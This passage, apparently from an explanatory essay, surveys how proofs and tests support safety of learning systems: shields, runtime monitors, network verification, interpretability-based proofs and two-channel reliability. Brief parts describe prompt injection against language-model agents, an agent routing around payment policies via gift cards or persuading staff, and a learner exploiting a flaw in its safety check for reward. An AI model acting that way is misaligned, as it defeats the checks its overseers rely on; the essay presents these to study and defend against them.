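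Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for a model of the environment as the main drawback of shields, and recent tools remove this drawback only for simulations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model from the code of a simulated grid world, so users never have to write or read it. This works because the code determines everything that can happen in the simulation, and no such code exists for a real corridor.

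In one of the tool's test worlds, the agent has to cross slippery ground without touching lava. Every step there may carry some risk, so the tool computes the risk of each action, and the user sets a threshold for it. But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

### When the world departs from the model

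A shield's guarantee ends when the environment does something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a game in which the agent automatically wins in that case, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If a new pump fills the tank at 3 litres a second, the shield will let a learner open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank will overflow.

A system can at least detect such a departure. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), start with a model of a machine and its surroundings that includes equations of motion, and with a computer-checked proof that a set of control choices is safe in that model. From the proof they derive two runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and signal when a stated condition fails:

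- The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is among those that the proof covers.
- The model monitor compares the situation before and after the last action, and checks whether the model allows such a change.

As long as the model monitor raises no alarm, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. After an alarm, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the learner never reaches an unsafe state during or after training. Their theorem holds for any method of reinforcement learning because it depends only on which actions the learner may choose.

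They tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran what each learner had learned from 12,848 starting positions:

| Result when the model was accurate | Learner with monitors | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

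The monitored learner's zero crashes match the theorem's prediction. It was also more likely than the ordinary learner to follow the car in front steadily, but it still lost that car from 96% of the positions, so the monitors prevented crashes without making it drive well. The ordinary learner was a weak baseline, since it crashed from 82% of the positions.

Fulton and Platzer then made the model wrong by randomly moving the cars closer together in 5% of the steps. The monitored learner crashed from 5 positions, and the ordinary one from 10,561. A variant that tried to return to situations covered by the model did slightly better when disturbances were frequent, crashing from 34 positions instead of 41 when they occurred in half of the steps. These results are encouraging, but no theorem guarantees them.

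Allowing every action after an alarm seems strange for a safety method. Fulton and Platzer do so because they think a model that has just proved wrong is no longer a good basis for forbidding anything. But a model can be wrong in a known direction. If the braking robot finds that the floor is more slippery than expected, that doesn't justify letting it accelerate.

The alarm may also come too late. Suppose the robot reaches the wet floor at 4 m/s and starts to brake 2 m from the obstacle. After a tenth of a second, its speed should have fallen to 3.6 m/s but is still 3.8 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The obstacle is now about 1.6 m away, and on this floor the robot needs another 3.6 m to stop. The collision is already unavoidable, even though the monitor has correctly detected that the proof does not apply.

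A later test shows that such monitors can still achieve a lot. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a single lane will not hit the one in front if it accepts only certain accelerations. The proof assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as any car can, while the car behind is guaranteed only weaker braking. They then trained a neural network to drive in a popular highway simulator, where other cars rarely brake hard.

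When the car in front made an emergency stop, the car controlled by the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the verified check in place, it never crashed, whether the check replaced an unsafe action with a fixed backup or with the safe action the network ranked highest. All the runs started from situations in which braking could still prevent a collision, because no check can help in other situations.

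Prebet and colleagues had more trouble matching the simulator to the model. The driving agents supplied with the simulator had a "brake" command that only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. A proof that the agent always sends this command in time would not have shown that the car slows down, so the researchers trained a network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

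The simulator also departed from the model so often that a strict model monitor would have switched off the shield most of the time. The researchers relaxed the monitor so that it checked only whether the car could still avoid a crash. This kept the shield working but made the monitor much less able to detect errors in the model. Engineers face the same choice with nearly every model of the physical world, because such models are almost always slightly wrong.

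### Several models at once

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) replace the single model with several candidates, each with its own proof and monitors. After every action, the agent discards any candidate that is inconsistent with what just happened. It may then take only actions that are safe in all the remaining candidates.

They prove by a short induction that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so the agent never discards it. Every action the agent takes must therefore be safe in that model, and so in reality.

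Suppose the two candidates for the braking robot are that the floor allows a deceleration b of exactly 4 m/s² and that it allows exactly 2 m/s². A robot with a gap of d metres can stop in time if its speed is at most √(2bd). With a 2 m gap, this limit is 4 m/s if b = 4, but only about 2.8 m/s if b = 2. While both candidates remain, the robot may travel at no more than 2.8 m/s.

The robot can find out which candidate is right by braking hard for a tenth of a second somewhere with plenty of room. If it slows by 0.4 m/s, it discards b = 2 and may then travel at 4 m/s. If it slows by 0.2 m/s, it discards b = 4 and keeps to the lower limit.

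Proofs determine which speeds are safe on each kind of floor, and the agent uses experience to rule out kinds of floor. In the EXPAI example, the robot kept braking too late on wet floors until a new granule had gained enough confidence. Here, the robot is restricted from the start because the floor might be wet, and experience can only lift that restriction.

Fulton and Platzer also describe an agent that chooses safe actions to tell the candidates apart. They prove that the agent will eventually discard every wrong candidate, as long as such an action is always available. But a robot in a crowded corridor, for example, may have no room for a braking test.

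The candidates come from a library of edits that change a model and its proof together. One edit adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and makes the controller more cautious to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. The simplest replaces a symbol, such as the one for braking strength, with a measured value. Designers usually make these edits in advance, because revising proofs takes too much computation to do while the car is moving.

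In the main experiment, the cruise-control car responded to its commands more or less strongly than expected, by a factor that varied between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent with several candidates had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. It also earned more reward than the 2018 method. The researchers had translated the monitors into Python by hand and simplified the motion into discrete steps, so the program they ran was not itself verified.

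The theorem requires one candidate to be accurate, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose someone has mopped only the far end of the corridor. The robot tests its brakes at the dry end, discards b = 2, and then reaches the wet part at 4 m/s with a 2 m gap. Neither candidate was accurate, because both assumed the same grip everywhere.

A designer could add a candidate in which the grip may vary between 2 and 4 m/s² from one metre to the next. That candidate would be accurate, but no braking test could refute it, so the robot would have to keep to 2.8 m/s permanently. Experience can lift a restriction only if the model behind that restriction makes a definite prediction that could turn out to be false.

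A compromise is to restore all the candidates from time to time. Fulton and Platzer did this in a simulation where a car crosses a junction with another car and then meets a pedestrian. They restarted with the full set of candidates for each task. The robot could do the same in every new corridor. It would lose some time repeating tests, and it would still be in danger if the floor changed halfway along a corridor.

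The published algorithm also has a gap when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. On ice with b = 0.5, the first hard braking rules out both of the robot's candidate models. Every action then counts as "safe in all remaining models" because none remain, so the robot may do anything. A designer should still plan for this case. A simple remedy is to make the robot brake as hard as it can and call for help when it has ruled out its last model.

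### Proofs about an agent's decisions

The checks described so far work with speeds and distances. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply proof at a higher level, to the part of a system that makes decisions. In their design, this part is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Separate control software handles perception and movement, and may include learned components.

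For example, a plan might state that an agent should go to the shop if it wants to eat and believes it has money but no food. A model checker can prove that the agent never sets off for the shop unless it believes it has money. The checker tries every combination of beliefs that the agent might receive from outside, so it needs no model of the world. Ten true-or-false beliefs give only 1,024 combinations at any moment.

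The result covers the decision, not its outcome, since the agent may be mistaken about the money. To conclude anything about the whole system, engineers need separate evidence about its sensors, motors and surroundings. In the later book *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher still treat decision-making as the core of what has to be verified.

Jilk objects that this verifies good intentions but leaves out the hard part. Suppose an agent has an inner component that can output only "choose a good action" or "choose a bad one". A programmer can easily prove that it always outputs "choose a good action", but the software around it determines what the agent actually does, so the proof doesn't show that the agent will act well. Jilk accepts that the decision layer of Fisher and colleagues is much more substantial than this, but argues that it has the same weakness, because someone still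 has to connect a symbol such as "person in the path" to camera images, and a symbol such as "stop" to the brakes.

This is a valid objection to calling the whole system safe, but a proof about decisions can still help investigators find what was at fault in an accident. Suppose a proof shows that the robot never decides to go on when it believes someone is in its path, but the robot hits a person anyway. Then either it did not believe the person was there, or the motors did not carry out its decision, or one of the proof's assumptions was false. Investigators can check the recorded beliefs to find out which. If the belief was missing, they know to examine the camera and the recognition software and need not suspect the plans.

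The answer also matters for blame. Courts treat a driver who did not see a pedestrian differently from one who saw the pedestrian and drove on. But ignorance is not always an excuse, for drivers or robots. An agent that never looks won't believe anyone is in its path, so it could satisfy the property while running people over. The specification should therefore also require the agent to look, for instance by checking its camera before entering each junction.

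An agent could have both kinds of check. A shield at the motors would limit the damage from mistaken beliefs, as long as the shield's own sensors worked. A verified decision layer could enforce rules that can't be expressed in terms of speeds and distances, such as never entering a patient's room without permission.

### Formal policies for language-model agents

Agents built on language models act mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to send an email, delete a file or make a payment. A fixed check can handle tool calls more easily than camera images because each call specifies the tool and its exact inputs.

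Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun (2025) designed a small language for such checks in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In their experiments, the checks took only milliseconds. The rules prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with agents that run code, and prevented all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks.

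People had written those rules. When OpenAI's language model o1 wrote the rules for the household tasks, about 96% of the dangers it flagged were real, but it found only about 71% of the dangers present. The check can work perfectly and still miss the remaining 29% or so, because no rule covers them.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) deals with a more specific threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The paper's system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every call. A policy could, for example, forbid the agent to send a confidential document to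 an address it found in a stranger's email.

On a benchmark of office tasks and similar work, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that does not depend on either model recognising the attack. The guarantee comes from the design, not from a machine-checked proof of the code that enforces it. Such a proof would be a natural next step, because that code does not learn.

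What a policy can express depends partly on how much history it records. A rule that payments over $100 need approval does not stop an agent from making ten payments of $90. Preventing that takes a rule about the day's total, which requires a record of earlier payments, just as the shield for the water tank has to record when the valve last moved.

Tools that run arbitrary programs are harder to control. By Rice's theorem, no check can decide for every program whether it will do something forbidden. A policy can limit which files and network addresses a program can reach, but it will allow anything the program does within those limits.

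Other harms depend on the meaning of a message. A policy can require that an email go only to the customer, but no one has a formula for whether the email is true, fair or manipulative. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's text can still make the assistant give its user a false summary of an email, because the summary need not involve any forbidden call. Developers could ask another language model to judge the text, but then the check is itself a learned component that nobody has proved correct.

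Blocking calls also does little to prevent harm from inaction. If a medical assistant reads a message that describes the signs of a stroke and does nothing, there is no call to block. A policy can require an alert whenever the "emergency" box on a form is ticked, but requiring one whenever a patient's own words suggest an emergency depends on another component that can reliably recognise this.

These omissions matter more as agents become more capable. In a 2014 essay, MIRI listed Simplex designs among possible fail-safes for AGI, but warned that an agent that does not help to regulate itself may use its abilities to find loopholes. An agent that cannot make a large payment might buy gift cards instead, or persuade an employee to make the payment. Each of its calls would comply with the policy, and a proof that the check works would still be correct.

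## What can be proved about the learned part itself?

A shield restricts what a learner can do but proves nothing about what it has learned. Today's agents store what they learn in neural networks instead of granules, so a lesson about wet floors may be spread over millions of numbers. Once training stops, however, those numbers stay the same, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. A basic network finishes after a known number of steps, so the undecidability of questions about general programs does not prevent proofs about it. The main limits are the computation required and whether anyone can write down the property to prove.

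### Local robustness in a network of two neurons

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0.

Researchers most often verify a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius ε if it gives the same answer for every input whose components each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. In a photograph, the components are the brightness values of the pixels.

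Suppose a robot drives along a wide corridor, x metres to the right of the centre line (negative if it is to the left). Its network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and the robot keeps its speed if y is below 1.5. To check robustness at x₀ = 0 with radius 0.7, a verifier can work out the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 0.7, so y lies between 0 and 1.4, and the robot always keeps its speed.

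With radius 1, these interval bounds put y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to show whether the property holds. In fact y never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time, but this is lost when each neuron is bounded separately. One remedy is to branch, treating x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case one neuron is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the property holds.

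Another remedy is to express the bounds as formulas in x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x and gives y ≤ 1 without any branching.

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are active, the remaining problem is linear, and standard methods solve it quickly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

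In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could quickly find one whenever one exists could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these problems asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such neuron for each condition can add up their outputs, and the total is 0 only if every condition holds.

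The network also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. It can do this with two more neurons for each variable, because ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both totals can be 0 would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

This is the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. If x lies between 0.2 and 1 in the corridor example, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so the verifier has nothing to branch on. If bounds settle 280 of 300 neurons in this way, at most 2²⁰ combinations remain, or about a million. The verifier can often rule out thousands of these at once, because it stops branching as soon as the bounds prove the property for a case in which only some of the neurons are settled.

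### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and branches on a neuron only when necessary.

Katz and colleagues applied their method to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and uses five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder to choose among five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools had handled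 networks with only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer.

These are machine properties, since they concern the advice a network gives for reported positions and not whether the aircraft actually avoid each other.

Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

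The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branching with bounds written as formulas and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

Most of these results are not formal verification in the strict sense, because the competition doesn't require a proof that a separate checker could examine. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. On 200 problems about image-recognition transformers, the tool ACT reported proving every property, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the scoring counted all 200 of ACT's answers as correct, although ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope to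 require proofs eventually.

A correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer rounds after every operation. If the exact value of an output is very close to the limit, rounding can push it over.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar numbers set by training). The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties. Companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are transformers, and the two networks in the competition's benchmark for image-recognition transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kimi K2 has more than ten million times as many. Some of the competition's image-generating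 networks also contain transformers and are larger than those two.

The number of parameters in a network is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. One of the hardest networks for most tools has just 275 parameters and controls a simplified drone. Only two tools proved any of its 68 true properties, which cover whole regions of flight states rather than inputs close to a single example.

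Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One network for recognising small images classified 83.5% of them correctly, and provably still classified 66.0% correctly when every brightness value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% correctly, and provably 35.5% under changes of that size. Neither network's accuracy would be acceptable for recognising pedestrians.

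### Properties that nobody can write down

There is no formal definition of a pedestrian, and more computing power would not supply one. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are quantities such as speed and course, so engineers can state in numbers what "far enough away" means.

For camera images, local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. But a brightness change of 1/255 is barely visible, while a pedestrian taking one step changes many pixels by far more. A proof about the labelled picture therefore does not necessarily cover the picture taken after that step.

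Some of the competition's benchmarks use properties that are closer to what people mean. One covers the changes in a picture that would result from moving the camera, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network generates road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the property covers every scene it can generate within a small range of settings. That is much closer to "a vehicle 10 metres ahead", but the proof then depends on the generated scenes resembling real roads.

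The benchmark safeNLP applies the same idea to sentences, including medical questions that people might ask a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and found the smallest box containing their lists. They then used the verifiers to try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

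The best tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. However, a counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

Proving that a model does no harm is even harder. A verifier that could handle a trillion parameters might prove that a language model never writes a certain password, because "these 12 characters in this order" is an exact definition. It could not prove that the model never reveals the password, since the model might spell it backwards or turn it into a riddle, and nobody can list every way of revealing something.

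### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

When a task does have an exact definition, scale is still a problem, but understanding how the network works may reduce it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 very small transformers. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. A computer can still try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which provides a result to compare with shorter proofs.

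The researchers first worked out the mechanism. The network gives each number a share of its "attention", and this share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. It then copies whatever received the most attention. A 50 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as a 47, but with the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the three 49s together get almost as much as the 50.

This structure makes many checks unnecessary. For example, if the network correctly handles the sequences that combine 17 and the final 6 with only 9s or only 4s, it must also handle 9, 4, 17, 6 correctly. Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, which makes the work on the order of 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power or higher.

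Even shorter proofs use the mechanism to group similar cases and assume the worst about each group. Some also replace part of the network with a simple approximation and assume the worst about whatever the approximation leaves out. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
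| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the path that bypasses the attention | about 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation's error | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the researchers' account of the mechanism matched the network more closely.

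These guarantees cover average accuracy, which is not what safety usually requires. A guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. Testing 3,000 random inputs would be enough to estimate the average to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with high confidence. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross says the project began as a way to get proofs and became a way to measure how good an explanation is.

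The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves ten errors of up to 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. Unless a proof can show that they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 1.

Layers make this worse because each one can magnify the errors of the one before. If every layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the error bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case guarantee to one about typical cases. This would allow for errors cancelling out, but it would no longer prove that the bound holds.

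Later work has extended the approach without removing this obstacle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) looks for explanations of one kind of layer that allow its behaviour to be bounded without running it on every input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a new handwritten proof for each network. It shows how to build a proof from the output of a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of a few features. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of a small language model but not for the whole model.

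The same work suggests making descriptions of networks simpler to reason about. Much of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. When the researchers penalised these interactions while training the crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

Other researchers use verification to check the explanations themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and uses neural-network verifiers to guarantee that a circuit remains a good explanation throughout a range of inputs.

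In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Earlier research had found two components in its first layer that appeared to detect repeated names. The team proved that one component would keep its attention on the same word in all 60 test sentences if the numbers representing the words changed very slightly. For the other component, their method could guarantee this in only one sentence. Inspecting single inputs had not revealed this difference.

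However, the allowed changes were far too small to turn one word into another. The results that span several layers also depend on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which may be reliable in practice but isn't a proof.

### What happens to a certificate when the network learns

A proof about a network applies to the weights it had at the time. Write the corridor network as

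y = w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x),

where both weights are 1. The robot provably keeps its speed anywhere within a metre of the centre line. If further training raises w₁ to 1.6, then y is 1.6 at x = 1 and the robot slows down there. The old proof is still correct, but it is about a network that no longer exists.

This is a greater problem for networks than for granules, because a single training step usually changes a large share of a network's weights.

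The simplest solution is to verify the new network from scratch. The fastest tools typically take two seconds on each of the easier ACAS Xu problems. At that rate, all 186 problems would take about six minutes. A developer could easily do this before each release, but doing it after each of a million training steps would take nearly 12 years.

A verifier can save work by reusing the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps a record of which neurons the verifier branched on and starts the new search from that record. For the corridor network, the verifier would begin by separating x ≥ 0 from x ≤ 0, since that worked last time, and would only have to recalculate the bounds. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this helps most when the weights have changed little. After a large change, many of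 the old results no longer hold, and the verifier may have to search even more.

Another option is to prove the property in advance for a range of weights, as *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes. If w₁ and w₂ are each between 0.6 and 1.4, then y is at most 1.4 within a metre of the centre line. Training can change the weights within this range without a new proof. A range from 0.4 to 1.6 would allow more learning, but the proof would fail because y could reach 1.6.

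Developers can also keep the learner within such a range. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) describes a method that computes a region of weights in which every network meets the specification. If a training update would move the weights outside the region, the method moves them back into it. In the example, it would reduce a w₁ of 1.6 to 1.4. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses. In the paper's tests, the method prevented networks from forgetting earlier skills at least as well as methods without a guarantee.

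However, the network cannot learn anything that requires weights outside the region. If someone puts shelves along the right-hand wall, slowing down at x = 1 may become sensible, but the limit on w₁ prevents the robot from learning this. People would have to change the specification first.

Many agents based on language models also learn without changing any weights, by writing notes that they read later. A proof about the weights remains valid, but the notes become part of the input. A local robustness certificate covers only inputs very close to the one it was made for, so a single new note can move the input outside the region it covers.

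## How can proofs and test results support one safety argument?

Nobody can prove that a learning robot will do no harm in a hospital, and no practical amount of testing can rule out its rarest failures. Whoever decides whether to allow it there will have some evidence from both proofs and tests, such as a proof about its braking comparison and a few thousand successful test stops. Steunebrink and colleagues call the two approaches complementary but do not explain how to combine their results.

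For the braking robot, "complementary" can have a precise meaning. By the theorem, the robot never hits the obstacle while the assumptions about floor, brakes and sensors hold. Every collision must therefore happen when some assumption is false, so

P(collision) ≤ P(some assumption is false).

A proof covers every case in which its assumptions hold, and engineers can use test results to estimate how often they hold. If engineers measure the floor's grip at 3,000 randomly chosen places and times and find enough grip every time, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a slippery floor is below 0.1%.

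Three thousand clean stops would have given the same 0.1% without the proof, but only for the version of the robot that was tested, and they would have to be repeated whenever the robot learned something. The proof relies instead on measurements of the floor's grip, which stay valid whatever the robot learns. These measurements also show the margin, which is hard to see from clean stops because a stop looks much the same on a floor that barely allows braking at 4 m/s² as on one that allows 8 m/s².

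### A complex system with a simple backup

Proof can also support a probabilistic claim when nobody is certain that the proved part has no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to do this for a system with two parts, called channels, either of which can make the system safe.

Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where two protection systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to call that much code faultless, so it was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might have been able to claim it had no design faults.

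With two complex channels, an assessor cannot multiply the failure probabilities to find how often both fail, because some demands are difficult for both. Suppose two braking programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, always on wet floors, and one demand in 100 is on a wet floor. Each program fails on a tenth of the demands on wet floors. Even if their failures there are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the overall rates would give one in a million.

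Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel, B. They call B perfect if it never has a critical failure, however long it runs. Write pfd(A) for the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and pnp(B) for the probability that B is not perfect. If both numbers are known, the argument is short:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
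2. A perfect B never fails, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. The probability of this is P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pnp(B).
4. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, not about this demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail this time. The first factor is therefore just pfd(A).

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B).

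The product is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, although B might still work on some of those demands. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

This number bounds an average, so it is easy to misread. Suppose engineers design and verify 100 checks equally carefully, but one has a flaw and the other 99 never fail. A company that installs one of these checks in 1,000 robots, each facing 100 demands a day, has a 99% chance of never seeing a failure and a 1% chance of seeing up to 100 a day. The average is one a day, as the bound implies, but no company would experience that average. The company should plan for the bad case, for instance by starting with ten robots.

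### What the proof contributes

A proof makes pnp(B) small but not zero. Perfection means that the critical failures never happen, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong. Assessors also have to allow for unverified parts and for errors in the tools. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pnp(B) between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software, though they admit that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. If the final tests of B reveal a single failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and B has to be replaced.

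Uncertainty about pfd(A) and pnp(B) can bring back the dependence that the argument removed. Suppose the assessors think there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the task. If they did, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, both numbers are practically zero. On average, pfd(A) is 10⁻³ and pnp(B) is 10⁻², as before. But the average of their product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, ten times the product of their averages, because the two numbers are high in the same case.

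Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that the system certainly fails if there is such a fault, which gives a bound of approximately

C + pfd(A) × pnp(B).

With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound in the first example rises from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better testing and better proofs then reduce the other two numbers to 10⁻⁴ each, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound stays just above 10⁻⁵. After that, engineers can lower the bound more by checking whether they understood the task than by improving either channel.

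Assessors can also work with confidence levels. If they are 95% confident that pfd(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pnp(B) is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This rule comes from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, and Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". It does not require the assessors' beliefs about the two channels to be independent. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails so rarely that it might as well be perfect.

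### When a learner with a check fits the model

The braking robot seems to fit this two-channel design well. Channel A is everything the robot has learned about when to brake, and channel B is the fixed comparison that overrides channel A. Either channel can stop the robot, and a stationary robot is usually safe.

The fit is much worse if both rely on the same sensor. For a system with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for shared mechanisms, so the failure rate is at most

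M + F × P,

where M is the rate of failures due to the shared mechanisms, F is the learner's own failure rate, and P is the probability that the check is imperfect. Suppose the learner fails to brake once in 1,000 hours and the check has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Both use one laser scanner, which overlooks an obstacle such as a glass door once in 10,000 hours. The bound is then 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about one failure in 9,000 hours. The scanner accounts for 91% of this, and a flawless check would improve the bound only to one in 10,000 hours. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as ultrasound, would help far more than another proof.

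A learner may also come to rely on its check. If the robot learns to leave all the braking to the comparison, A fails on every demand, and the bound becomes pnp(B), which is 1% in the example.

Step 4 fails if the learner keeps learning alongside the check. Suppose the comparison has a flaw that lets the robot keep its speed when it approaches an obstacle at a certain angle. A robot rewarded for fast deliveries could learn that this angle saves time and use it more often. The flaw in B would then make A's failures more likely, so developers could no longer multiply by the pfd(A) they measured earlier. To avoid this, they could stop the learning before testing or repeat the test after each period of learning.

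Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Braking needlessly delays a delivery robot by a few seconds, but shutting down an aircraft's controls in flight may destroy the aircraft. For systems like the aircraft, the check has to be reliable both at intervening when it should and at not intervening otherwise.

### Adding clean operation to a proof

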